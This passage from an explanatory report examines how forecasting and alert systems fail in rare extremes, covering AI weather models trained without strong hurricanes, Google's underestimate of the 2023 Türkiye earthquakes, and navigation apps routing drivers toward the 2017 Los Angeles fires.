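A newer forecast might not correct the advice in time. In the experiment, when noTC started from a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. If the county's model did the same, the next day's update could show a Category 4 storm at sea and still predict a Category 3 at landfall. By the time officials decided to trust the measurements over the forecast, fewer than 36 hours would remain.

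Running the model many times might not help either. Forecasters often treat disagreement among runs as a sign of uncertainty, but every noTC run for Lee stayed above 980 hPa, so an operator looking at the spread would have had no reason to doubt the advice.

### Strong storms from another ocean

The versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better. Sun's team tested noWP on the 13 Western Pacific storms and noNA on the four North Atlantic ones. Both forecast that every storm would strengthen, from either starting point, and in many cases the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned from strong storms in one ocean to storms in another. This surprised the team because the inputs implicitly indicate where on Earth a storm is.

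The evidence is stronger for the Pacific than for the Atlantic. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the data removed from noTC's training set, and the North Atlantic for about 9%. The noNA version therefore kept roughly nine tenths of the strong-storm data, and it was tested on only four storms. Neither version matched Full overall. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data contained fewer intense storms, in which case the number of examples would matter as well as their location.

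Examples of low pressure outside the tropics did not help the model at all. The noTC training data contained many mid-latitude winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa, some as low as in a Category 5 hurricane. But these storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while a tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Falling pressure is closely associated with rising wind in the tropics, whereas very low pressure often occurs with light wind in the middle latitudes.

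Developers assembling training data therefore need to check whether it includes strong events that develop in the same way as those the model must forecast. Checking only for pressures below 970 hPa somewhere in the world would not have revealed the gap in noTC's training data. For a model meant to forecast hurricanes in Florida, typhoons near Japan are better training data than winter storms over the North Atlantic, even though the winter storms are closer.

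*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a study of a similar case outside the laboratory. The study found that GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's own AI model, forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the highest value in the training data for that region. The study attributes this to learning from other regions, which it calls "translocation". Translocation could also explain the noWP results, but it would not help a model forecast a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979.

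### What to do when no such storm exists

Developers often make rare cases count for more during training, but as Sun and colleagues point out, this requires at least some such cases, so it won't work for storms stronger than any on record. They consider it more promising to create artificial storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. One method, rare-event sampling, runs a physics model many times and concentrates computing on the runs that are heading towards an extreme. A fast AI model could help pick those runs. Researchers still don't know how to insert artificial storms into realistic global weather without causing other errors.

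Another common proposal is to make the model obey physical laws. Sun's team checked one of them, gradient-wind balance, which links pressure and wind in a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a given pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind around the centre, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side represents the inward pull of low pressure, and the right side represents the centrifugal and Coriolis forces that balance it.

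The storms in ERA5 obey this law. Forecasts from both Full and noTC broke it within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and Full's forecasts were no more consistent with it overall. Since Full still forecast strong storms, breaking the law cannot be the main reason noTC failed to forecast them, and enforcing it might not fix the problem.

Generative models, which produce artificial examples, may be another source of storms. In 2025 Sun and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown such models producing physically realistic extremes beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) has since reported a relevant test with a rainfall model called StormGen. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 versions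 of each from that storm's initial rainfall. Many of the generated storms fell in the withheld range.

However, StormGen's developers instructed it to generate an extreme type of storm, whereas an ordinary forecast model would have to recognise the danger without such an instruction. The result is therefore better evidence that generated storms could fill gaps in training data than that a forecast model can extrapolate by itself. It does not show whether a forecast model trained on such storms would predict a real storm like Harvey.

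### How far the experiment generalises

Sun's team chose FourCastNet, a 2022 model, because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and because it costs far less to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. The team speculates that newer models would fail in the same way, since they also learn to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. Testing the published models on recent hurricanes wouldn't settle this, because those models were trained on strong storms. Researchers would have to remove those storms from the training data and retrain the models.

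The storm categories are also only approximate. ERA5 stores the weather on a grid of a quarter of a degree, about 28 km at the equator, which is too coarse for the core of a hurricane, so its storms are weaker than the real ones. In reality, five to seven storms a year reach Category 5, which would be 30 to 42 over the test period, but only 20 met the team's threshold in ERA5. One of those 20 was not a real storm but an error by the physics model behind ERA5. The median pressure of Category 3 storms in ERA5 is 987 hPa, so the 988 hPa cut-off probably missed some of them. These problems don't undermine the comparison between versions, which were all trained on ERA5 and given the same test, but the results do not measure how many miles per hour off a real forecast would be.

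Finally, the experiment tests what happens when strong hurricanes are completely absent from the training data. Real training data contain some Category 5 storms, and Full, which was trained on them, did fairly well. The closest real equivalent to noTC's situation would be a storm much stronger than any on record worldwide, or a hazard with no severe cases on record.

### Newer AI models on record-breaking weather

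Nobody has repeated the deletion experiment with a newer leading model, so the next best evidence comes from weather that broke local records. Zhang and colleagues found that the physics model HRES forecast such weather better than three AI models in both 2018 and 2020. The 2020 sample alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can supply thousands. HRES's lead was largest for short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so checking one against another protects an operator less than it would if their errors were independent.

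For hurricanes, wind is the most relevant of the three. The counts by Biegert and colleagues behind the earlier table for heat give these figures for cold and wind, over land and one to ten days ahead:

| Model | Recall, cold | Precision, cold | Recall, wind | Precision, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 51% | 54% | 38% | 38% |
| GraphCast | 30% | 63% | 9% | 32% |
| Aurora | 35% | 78% | 10% | 64% |
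| Pangu-Weather | 6% | 57% | 4% | 24% |

All three AI models missed at least nine in ten wind records, a much worse result than for heat. HRES also did poorly, missing about six in ten.

Researchers dispute whether such misses show that a model cannot extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average will look worse when it is checked only on more extreme days. Suppose the forecast is 30 °C every day and the actual temperature is equally likely to fall anywhere from 27 to 33 °C. On days above 31 °C, the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average, and on days above 32 °C it is 2.5 degrees too low. The error grows even though nothing in this example limits what the forecaster can predict. This weakens the inference that Zhang and colleagues drew from errors that grow with the size of the record. It does not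 affect the hurricane experiment, because Sun's team checked all versions of the model on the same storms, and only those trained with strong storms somewhere in the world reached realistic pressures.

The results also depend on which dataset supplies the true values. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. Only 317,268 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven's team repeated the 2020 comparison, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset.

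The strongest reports of success come from AI models that produce many possible forecasts. For the heatwave of 19 July 2022, Wessel and colleagues show that the temperature in London was higher than in any of the physics model's runs from 36 and 12 hours before, while the AI models still gave substantial probability to values near it. Van Velthoven's team went further and asked what happens well beyond a record. They measured the depth of a record as

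d = (x − r) / s,

where x is the new value, r is the old record for that place and month, and s is how much the monthly extreme typically varies from year to year. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 43 °C has a depth of 2.

They compared four AI models with the European Centre's physics model, which was also run many times. The score they used covers only the range beyond the threshold but penalises both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18% to 34% better for record heat and 34% to 41% better for record cold. For wind, three of them scored 16% to 19% better, while the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse. For heat beyond a depth of 2, the AI models' lead grew to between 55% and 62%.

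That last figure is a weaker guide to performance in dangerous heat than it seems. Only 28 cases of heat went beyond a depth of 2, and some probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics model forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained much of their lead by giving fewer false alarms. WeatherNext 2, one of the four AI models, scored 61% better than the physics model over all days, but 18% worse on a related score for the 28 cases alone. Scoring only those cases favours a model that predicts extremes too often, but someone deciding whether to check on an elderly neighbour would still want to know both results.

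As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, these are only local records, so success on them could come from the same kind of transfer that helped noWP, and it does not contradict the failure of noTC. The newer results do show that AI models can be useful beyond local experience, at least for temperature. According to Wessel and colleagues, it is still an open question whether AI models can forecast hurricanes or extreme rain beyond anything in the historical record.

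The evidence on rain is mixed. An earlier paper by Biegert and others, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), includes rainfall among its extremes and finds that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. But it statistically corrects each model's forecasts using the same data it then scores them on. Van Velthoven's team notes that an operator, who has to make the correction before the event, might not get the same improvement.

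Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study by Zhang and colleagues, says in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Physics World reports that his group is now testing AI models that produce many possible forecasts. The group's paper recommends running physics-based and AI models side by side.

Forecasters can also combine AI and physics models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a study in which a regional physics model took the weather at the edges of its area from Pangu-Weather instead of a global physics model. For the North China floods of July 2023, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

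## Phone earthquake alerts in Türkiye in 2023

On 6 February 2023, two large earthquakes in south-eastern Türkiye killed more than 55,000 people. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which warns phone users of approaching shaking and tells them how to protect themselves, was running at the time. An earthquake warning system has only seconds to correct an estimate that is too low. Google's system underestimated both earthquakes, and very few people received its strongest warning.

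The system is a recommender only in the broad sense. Its safety advice is fixed, and the error was in its estimate of the earthquake's size, which determines who gets which alert. Machine learning probably did not cause the failure. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, the system relies on classic signal-processing rules, and Google has only recently begun to add AI models.

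### From shaking phones to an alert

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second and are generally weaker, while S-waves travel at only 3 to 4 km per second but cause most of the damage, as Mint's *Google alerted users seconds before Venezuela's earthquake* explains. A warning sent over the internet can overtake both. S-waves moving at 3.5 km per second take about 29 seconds to reach someone 100 km from the epicentre, so an alert sent 7 seconds after the earthquake starts gives that person about 22 seconds of warning. Someone 20 km away would receive the same alert after the S-waves had arrived.

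The alert system uses Android phones as its sensors. Every Android phone has an accelerometer, which also rotates the screen display when the user turns the phone. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, 2025), a paper in *Science* by Allen and colleagues at Google, describes how the system detects earthquakes. When a phone that is lying still registers a sudden jump in acceleration, it sends the reading and its approximate location to Google's servers. A single jump may only mean that someone bumped the table, so the servers look for an earthquake that would explain the times and places of many such signals. When an earthquake fits the signals well enough, the servers declare it and estimate its location, starting time and magnitude from the arrival times and strength of the P- and S-waves.

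Magnitude measures the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity measures how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. The system uses both to decide whom to warn. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds, with intensity on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. The system sends alerts only if the estimated magnitude is above about 4.5. People get a "Be Aware" alert where the system expects an MMI of 3 or 4, which is weak or light shaking. This alert is an ordinary notification and makes no sound on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. People get a "Take Action" alert where the system expects an MMI of 5 or more. This alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone.

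The servers keep revising the magnitude as more signals arrive, and they alert a wider area if it rises enough. Mousavi and colleagues list the estimates for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. These are the ones that led to the first and last alerts, with two from in between:

| Seconds after the start | Estimated magnitude | Be Aware radius | Take Action radius |
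|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | none |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km |

When the system estimates a magnitude just under 5, it warns people of light shaking over a fairly wide area but sends almost nobody the stronger alert.

### What happened on 6 February

The first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, began at 04:17 local time. Google's alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never raised the estimate above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. About half a million phones within 64 km received a Be Aware alert. About ten million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have received the Take Action alert, some of them up to 35 seconds before the shaking, but the system sent only 469 (BBC's *Google failed to warn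 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*), a recall of about one in 21,000.

The choice of alert mattered more because many people were asleep at that hour and, as the BBC points out, only a Take Action alert would have woken them.

The second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, struck about nine hours later. This time the first estimate was 6.1 and the highest was 6.3. Nearly four million phones received a Be Aware alert, in some places more than a minute before the shaking, but only 8,158 received a Take Action alert.

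Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so these errors are larger than they look. The energy that an earthquake radiates grows as 10 to the power of 1.5 times its magnitude. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of

10^(1.5 × (actual magnitude − estimated magnitude)).

For the first earthquake, this gives

10^(1.5 × (7.8 − 4.9)) = 10^4.35 ≈ 22,000 for the highest estimate, and

10^(1.5 × (7.8 − 4.5)) = 10^4.95 ≈ 89,000 for the lowest.

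For the second, the factor was between about 60 and 130.

The error shrank the area that received each alert. An estimate of 4.9 gives a Take Action radius of a few kilometres at most, when the alert should have reached 158 km. The ground in any one town did not shake 22,000 times as hard as the system expected, because a great earthquake spreads its energy along a much longer fault and over a longer time.

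### How far a lack of large earthquakes was to blame

Allen's paper, as quoted by the BBC, attributes the failure to "limitations to the detection algorithms". Neowin and The Decoder describe three of these limitations.

The first problem was a time limit. The system used only 10 seconds of data to estimate an earthquake's size, but the fault in the first earthquake kept breaking for about 80 seconds, along 350 km. The second problem was that some of the phones were noisy and triggered late, especially in the first earthquake, which made the signal harder to interpret. The third was that Be Aware alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the accelerometers the system was using to measure the earthquake.

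More records of great earthquakes would not by themselves have fixed any of these problems. But a shortage of past examples may well explain why Google's engineers hadn't found the time limit earlier. Ten seconds can be enough for a moderate earthquake. In the 2025 example, the estimate came close to its final value within 12 seconds of the first detection. The 7.8 earthquake was the strongest that the system detected in its first three years, so the people who tuned the rules hadn't seen the system handle one that severe. Noisy phones and vibrating alerts, by contrast, could have affected smaller earthquakes too, so the engineers could have noticed those problems sooner.

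Google put more weight on the earthquake's size in its explanation to the BBC, saying that all such warning systems have trouble tuning their algorithms for very large earthquakes. The reason is physical as well as statistical. Mousavi, who works on the system at Google and is also a professor at Harvard, says in an article by Simon (2026), *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, that the final magnitude is difficult to estimate precisely until the fault has finished breaking. Seismologists disagree about how much the first seconds of an earthquake reveal about its final size. If great earthquakes begin exactly like moderate ones, no amount of past data would let a system tell them apart at the start.

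A second phone system shows that a useful early warning was possible that night. Earthquake Network (EQN), an app that people install themselves, had only 33,000 users in Türkiye. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that EQN detected the first earthquake after 12.1 seconds, using 20 phones, and sent its alert 0.7 seconds later. It warned 382 users within 141 km to expect strong shaking. Some in the worst-hit areas had up to 58 seconds before the shaking became strong. Finazzi developed EQN, so this is not an independent evaluation, but the team measured the warning times against recordings from Türkiye's official seismic stations.

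EQN doesn't wait to see how long the fault keeps breaking. Each phone reports its strongest acceleration over three seconds, and the server takes the median, a, in metres per second squared. The magnitude M is then

M = ln((a − 0.050) / 0.0017).

A median of 2.1, for example, gives a magnitude of 7.1. The expected intensity I at a distance of r km from the source follows from a second formula:

I = 1.03M − 2.15 log₁₀ r + 2.31.

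EQN issues its strong warning wherever the intensity is at least 5. The 141 km radius of that warning implies an estimated magnitude of about 7.1, which was still 0.7 too low. EQN warned users in Antakya, 146 km from the epicentre, of only moderate shaking, but the intensity there reached 11. Their alert did come about 60 seconds before the strong shaking.

Finazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they had first calibrated the magnitude formula on only a few large earthquakes, so a lack of examples didn't make a gross underestimate inevitable. But one success doesn't prove that the formula works for large earthquakes in general, and the team notes that some studies have not confirmed that early shaking predicts final size. Later the same day, EQN missed the second earthquake for an unrelated reason. Its users in Türkiye had increased from 33,000 to 225,000 within hours, which overloaded the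 servers.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each fault contributed to Google's failure. Rerunning the old algorithm with one fault corrected at a time would show this, but the news accounts describe only a run with the revised algorithm as a whole.

### A repair tested on the same earthquake

Google extended the time limit from 10 to 30 seconds, became more selective about which phones it uses, and stopped Be Aware alerts from making phones vibrate. When its researchers then simulated the first earthquake again, the system estimated a magnitude of 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and 7.4 after 24 seconds. It would have generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

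The improvement is huge, but the replay is weak evidence that the system would handle the next great earthquake. The engineers already knew the correct magnitude and had chosen their changes after studying what went wrong in this event. They could have passed the same test by adding 3 to every magnitude estimate, which would have caused many false alarms after small tremors elsewhere. The actual changes are much more sensible. A longer time limit should help with any fault that takes a long time to break, but the replay doesn't test whether it helps in other earthquakes.

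A stronger test would use large earthquakes that the engineers had not used when revising the system, and many small ones to check for false alarms. The second earthquake of 6 February could have been a partial test of this kind, but Neowin and the BBC mention a replay of only the first.

Some of the 10 million alerts might also have arrived too late. In the 24 seconds before the magnitude estimate reached 7.4, S-waves would have travelled roughly 70 to 85 km and passed many towns. They would have reached Gaziantep and Kahramanmaraş, less than 40 km from the epicentre, after 11 to 13 seconds. Earlier, lower estimates might have triggered some Take Action alerts by then. But the 35 seconds in the news reports is the longest warning anyone would have received, and people close to the epicentre would have had far less or none.

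Google's post about the *Science* paper, Stogaitis (2025), *Android Earthquake Alerts*, also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. A median is even less sensitive to a disaster than an average. If a system estimates the magnitudes of a thousand earthquakes, the median error is the same whether it is wrong by 2.9 or by 1 on one of them.

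### Later earthquakes

The 2025 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara is the best-documented later case. Mousavi and colleagues counted everyone living in the area, whether or not they had an Android phone. By that measure, 90% of the people in the area with at least weak shaking lived where a Be Aware alert arrived in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds. Precision was 99%.

About 8 million people lived where the shaking reached an MMI of 5 or more. The stronger alert, Take Action, covered only 117,000 of them, or about 1%, and reached them 7 to 18 seconds after that level of shaking had begun. Most had already received a Be Aware alert, which was useful because the earthquake struck just before 1 p.m. The paper acknowledges that Be Aware alerts would mostly have failed to wake people at night, and that judging the system by them "obscures critical performance gaps".

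Mousavi and colleagues attribute the missing Take Action alerts to the magnitude estimate, which reached only 6.04 instead of 6.2. Judging by their figures, the estimated depth also seems to have contributed. When the magnitude estimate was 6.04, the system placed the earthquake 32 km deep, although its real depth was 10 to 15 km. Seven seconds later, the system had lowered its estimates to magnitude 5.82 and a depth of 12 km, and the Take Action radius had grown from 29 to 37 km despite the lower magnitude.

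Google's system also underestimated an aftershock about two minutes after the main earthquake and sent no alert for it. The system estimated a magnitude of 4.13, while different agencies put it at 4.7 to 5.9. Lingering shaking from the first earthquake made the aftershock harder to measure, and the paper suggests that people picking up their phones after the first alert may have added to the difficulty. The system uses those phones as sensors, and although it can stop its alerts from making them vibrate, it can't prevent people from moving them.

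Even perfect alerts in 2025 would not have shown whether Google had fixed the problem of 2023, because the 2025 earthquake was magnitude 6.2. The paper calls that magnitude a relative "sweet spot", large enough for widespread alerts but below the range in which magnitude estimates tend to level off while the earthquake is still growing.

Two earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, were a harder test of the system. They came only 39 seconds apart, according to Hindustan Times' *Heads-up of seconds in Venezuela*, and killed more than 2,000 people. Simon reports that the system sent 11.4 million alerts, of which 1.4 million (12%) were Take Action alerts. That share is close to the 13% in the replay and far above the 0.1% in the first earthquake of 2023. It depends partly on where people live, but the increase is large enough to suggest that the system now recognises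 large earthquakes much better.

It is unclear how much better, because neither Simon nor Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview with Mousavi, gives the number of people who experienced strong shaking, which is needed to calculate recall. Mint describes a screenshot of one alert that showed a magnitude of 6.2. Compared with 7.2, that understates the energy by a factor of about 32, though it may have been an early estimate that the system later raised.

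In the interview, Mousavi counts hundreds of videos and thousands of grateful comments among the most robust evidence that the system worked. In some videos the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. These are good evidence that some people got a timely warning, but people who received no alert could not have filmed one. The survey built into the alerts has the same gap because, as Mousavi says, it reaches only people who received an alert. In 2023 such a survey would have left out nearly all of the ten million people who should have received a Take Action alert.

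The March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar would be another important test because its magnitude was 7.7, almost as large as that of the first earthquake in Türkiye. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed in Myanmar but had received no answer when it published its article that July. The Decoder also reported that Google had released no data.

### Two years before the figures came out

After the 2023 earthquakes, BBC reporters spent months asking people across the disaster zone whether they had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake struck, and found nobody who had. Google told the BBC that year that the system had "performed well". According to Android Central's *Google admits its alert system failed to accurately warn people*, it also said it was "confident that this system fired and sent alerts". The second statement was true, since half a million Be Aware alerts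 had gone out, but it left out that only 469 people had been sent a Take Action alert. Google's account of the failure appeared in *Science* in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the earthquakes. Stogaitis's post about the paper gives three examples of the system's performance, all successes.

Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was "really frustrated that it took so long", given that people had died. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that governments may decide they don't need their own warning system because Google provides one. To make that decision sensibly, they would have to know how often Google's system fails. Google says its system only supplements national ones, but Türkiye had no national public warning system.

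The delay also misled specialists. In February 2024, a year after the disaster, Finazzi and colleagues wrote in a scientific journal that EQN was "apparently the only one operating during this earthquake", and cited the BBC's investigation as evidence that Google's system had failed to alert people. The real problem was that Google's system had detected the earthquake within seconds but wrongly estimated that it was small. Anyone studying the disaster at that point would have looked instead for a reason why the system sent nothing.

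## Navigation apps during the 2017 Los Angeles fires

Google's earthquake system gave the wrong advice because its estimate of the earthquake was wrong, but a navigation app can misdirect people even when its estimates are right. In December 2017, while wildfires burned around Los Angeles, drivers complained that Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps were sending them towards the flames. Empty roads normally make good routes, but some of these roads were probably empty because people had fled. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of concept shift, a change in the relation between input and outcome. It is much less clear how often the apps actually sent drivers towards the fires.

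### How an app picks a route

A navigation app divides the road network into short segments and estimates how long each one will take to drive. The expected time for a route r with n segments is

T(r) = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

and the app recommends the route with the smallest total. Chen, Shafi and Chen (2020), in *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas*, describe how a widely used traffic simulator does this. It averages the last few measurements for each road, so that one odd reading doesn't divert everyone, and each car periodically looks for a faster path. Commercial apps keep their formulas secret. According to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), they also consider distance and whether a street is a main road, and Waze was known for giving short trips more weight than main roads.

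Here is an invented example. A driver can cross a range of hills by a boulevard or by a residential hill road, each made up of two segments. A fire then closes the nearby freeway, which adds traffic to the boulevard, and officials evacuate the hill road. The times are in minutes:

| | Ordinary morning | Fire, before the evacuation | Fire, after the evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulevard | 12 + 18 = 30 | 16 + 24 = 40 | 16 + 24 = 40 |
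| Hill road | 20 + 25 = 45 | 20 + 25 = 45 | 11 + 14 = 25 |

The app recommends the boulevard until the residents have left, then switches to the hill road, which is now 15 minutes faster because it is empty.

The estimate of 25 minutes may be exactly right, but the app's calculation doesn't include danger. A developer who compared predicted and actual arrival times would find no error. Adding past fires to the training data might not help either, because the app would correctly learn that evacuated roads are fast.

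Live traffic data would correct the advice only after the hill road had filled up. As more drivers take the road, it slows down, and the app eventually stops recommending it. On an ordinary day this spreads the traffic usefully, but in an evacuation the road has to stay clear for residents and fire engines.

### From 6 to 8 December 2017

On the morning of Wednesday 6 December, the Skirball Fire was burning in the hillside neighbourhood of Bel Air and had closed part of Interstate 405. This freeway links the San Fernando Valley with the west side of Los Angeles, so thousands of drivers had to find another way through the hills. The fire forced the evacuation of more than 700 homes and had destroyed four by the next morning, according to Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017).

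Drivers began to complain on Twitter. One wrote that Waze had suggested a route through a wildfire to save him eight minutes. A USA Today reporter asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center that avoided the closed freeway (KARE 11, 2017). The app suggested Bellagio Road, which leads into the middle of Bel Air. A police officer at the junction was turning drivers away, but Waze showed neither the closure nor the fire.

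At a press conference that day, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because they were directing users to streets in burning neighbourhoods, the Los Angeles Times reported.

On Thursday, Waze announced that it had worked with the city's transportation department (LADOT) to close about 110 road segments in its app, and that it had marked 16 shelters. The same day, a Waze spokeswoman told Carrier Management that about 150 segments were closed. Waze told Inverse that the number was about 443 by Friday afternoon (*California Fires*, 2017).

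The apps routed drivers around closed roads without explaining why. On Thursday, USA Today asked for directions from Los Angeles to Santa Paula, between which the fires had closed many roads. Waze replaced the usual freeways with back roads, and Google Maps and Apple Maps gave similar routes. None of them mentioned a fire. A driver who saw only an unusual detour might well have ignored it and tried the familiar road.

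Koretz (2017), the city council member for a district that includes Bel Air, wrote in a motion on 8 December that the apps had recommended streets in evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic". He asked the fire and transportation departments to report on their efforts to stop this from happening again.

### Why the closures were late

Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo told Carrier Management that the fires were moving so fast that Waze was struggling to keep up with their location. She told USA Today that the app would normally have shown such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. But the company said in a statement to Inverse that "the process worked as efficiently as it could".

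Part of the delay came before closure reports reached Waze. LADOT officials told KPCC that a closure reported by officers on the street went through several verification checks before the department sent it to Waze. The department had no arrangement to send closures to Google Maps, which took some alerts from Waze. KPCC also reports that nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone.

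The city's transportation department, LADOT, had identified only 13 of the first 110 closed segments on the map, according to Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*. The others presumably came from Waze's volunteer map editors and its users. But an evacuated street has few drivers to report it. One user complained that Waze would not let him mark the freeway as closed because he wasn't near it. That rule makes sense as a protection against pranks, but it excludes anyone who has learned about a fire from the news and stayed away.

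### How often it happened

The AI Incident Database lists the case as "Waze Navigates Motorists into Wildfires", which is more definite than the evidence supports. The evidence consists of drivers' posts, one reporter's experience and statements by officials. None includes a count of misdirected drivers, and the companies did not publish the routes they had recommended.

Rosario Herrera, an LAPD spokeswoman, told Jalopnik that she knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire, and that the warning was preventive. But Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that had followed an app. Both accounts could be true, since a driver turned back at a roadblock never reaches the fire. Another spokesman told Slate that the police were asking people to use the apps with caution in some areas,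 not to stop using them. Slate's reporter concluded that the department was not alleging a systematic fault.

Koretz went further, telling City News Service that the apps had steered drivers into "life-threatening danger" and that the extra cars had congested streets needed for the evacuation and for fire engines. He may have been right, but he had criticized the apps before the fire, and his motion gives no source for its claim about why the apps sent drivers down those streets. KPCC describes the same explanation only as a possibility.

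The posts on Twitter don't all describe the same problem. One driver complained that all three apps seemed to treat the 405 as a usable route to work, straight through the fire. An app without data on the closure would make that mistake even if it had no tendency to favour evacuated streets.

### A wrong model or a late report

The routes through Bel Air also have a simpler possible explanation. Residents along the 405 had complained for years that Waze sent heavy traffic through their narrow canyon roads. When the freeway closed, the app may have recommended its usual shortcut to many more people. In the invented example, if the boulevard had slowed to 60 minutes, the hill road would have been faster at 45 minutes even with all its usual traffic. The app would therefore have recommended the dangerous road even without an evacuation, though an evacuation would have made that road look even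 better.

The app companies could have tested this by rerunning the morning's requests with ordinary traffic speeds restored to the evacuated streets. If the app still recommended Bel Air, congestion elsewhere and missing closures would be enough to explain the advice. If it switched to other roads, the empty streets would be responsible. No one has published such a test, so the changed relation is a plausible but unproven explanation.

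To avoid evacuation zones, Waze needed both a change to its code and data on where the zones were, although Koretz told City News Service that "a simple change in the program code" would prevent a repeat. Late closure reports matter less if an app prefers main roads, and an app that doesn't account for danger can still give safe directions if it receives every closure on time. In Los Angeles, the reports were late and the app favoured shortcuts.

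### Closures as a hard constraint

The usual remedy is to remove closed roads before searching for the fastest route. The app then minimises the travel time T(r) only over routes that contain no segment from a list C of closed segments. This is called a hard constraint because no time saving can outweigh it.

Instead of closing roads, an app could add a penalty for danger to each road's travel time, but someone would have to choose its size. In the example, the evacuated road is 15 minutes faster, so with a 10-minute penalty the app would still send drivers into the fire. Estimating the right penalty would take data on how dangerous such roads are, which is scarce because severe fires are rare. A closure needs no training data and works the same way for a burst water main as for a fire worse than any on record, as long as someone reports it correctly and in time.

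If a navigation app marked every street in an evacuation zone as closed, it could not give residents inside a route out. The app has to block trips into and through the zone while guiding people out of it. It also needs a working connection to receive new closures. *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019* (Wong, Broader and Shaheen, 2020) reports that the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed telephone lines and cut power, which hampered communication with residents.

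Showing an open road as closed can also do harm. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry when it was open. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* reports that the app diverted traffic, including a coach and motorhomes, onto a single-track road with no passing places. From Friday to Monday, people in three villages had trouble leaving home and feared an ambulance or fire engine would not get through. Google blamed a technical problem and gave no further details. LADOT's checks slowed its reports in 2017, but some checking is necessary to prevent errors like this.

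### What changed after 2017

Koretz's motion was still in committee in July 2018, when the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) asked the city to take it up again. A separate effort dealt mainly with everyday shortcuts. In Los Angeles City Council's *Mobile Mapping Applications (Apps) / Impact to Neighborhood City Streets* (2018), the transportation committee recommended that LADOT negotiate data-sharing agreements with the app companies, and it listed emergencies among the criteria for deciding which streets to protect. A follow-up recommendation, Los Angeles City Council's *CF 18-0304 AT CITY COUNCIL 04/30/2019* (2019), added a pilot programme under which companies would have to limit traffic on the listed streets in return for the city's data. A fixed list could keep drivers off narrow canyon roads, but it would not show where a new fire was.

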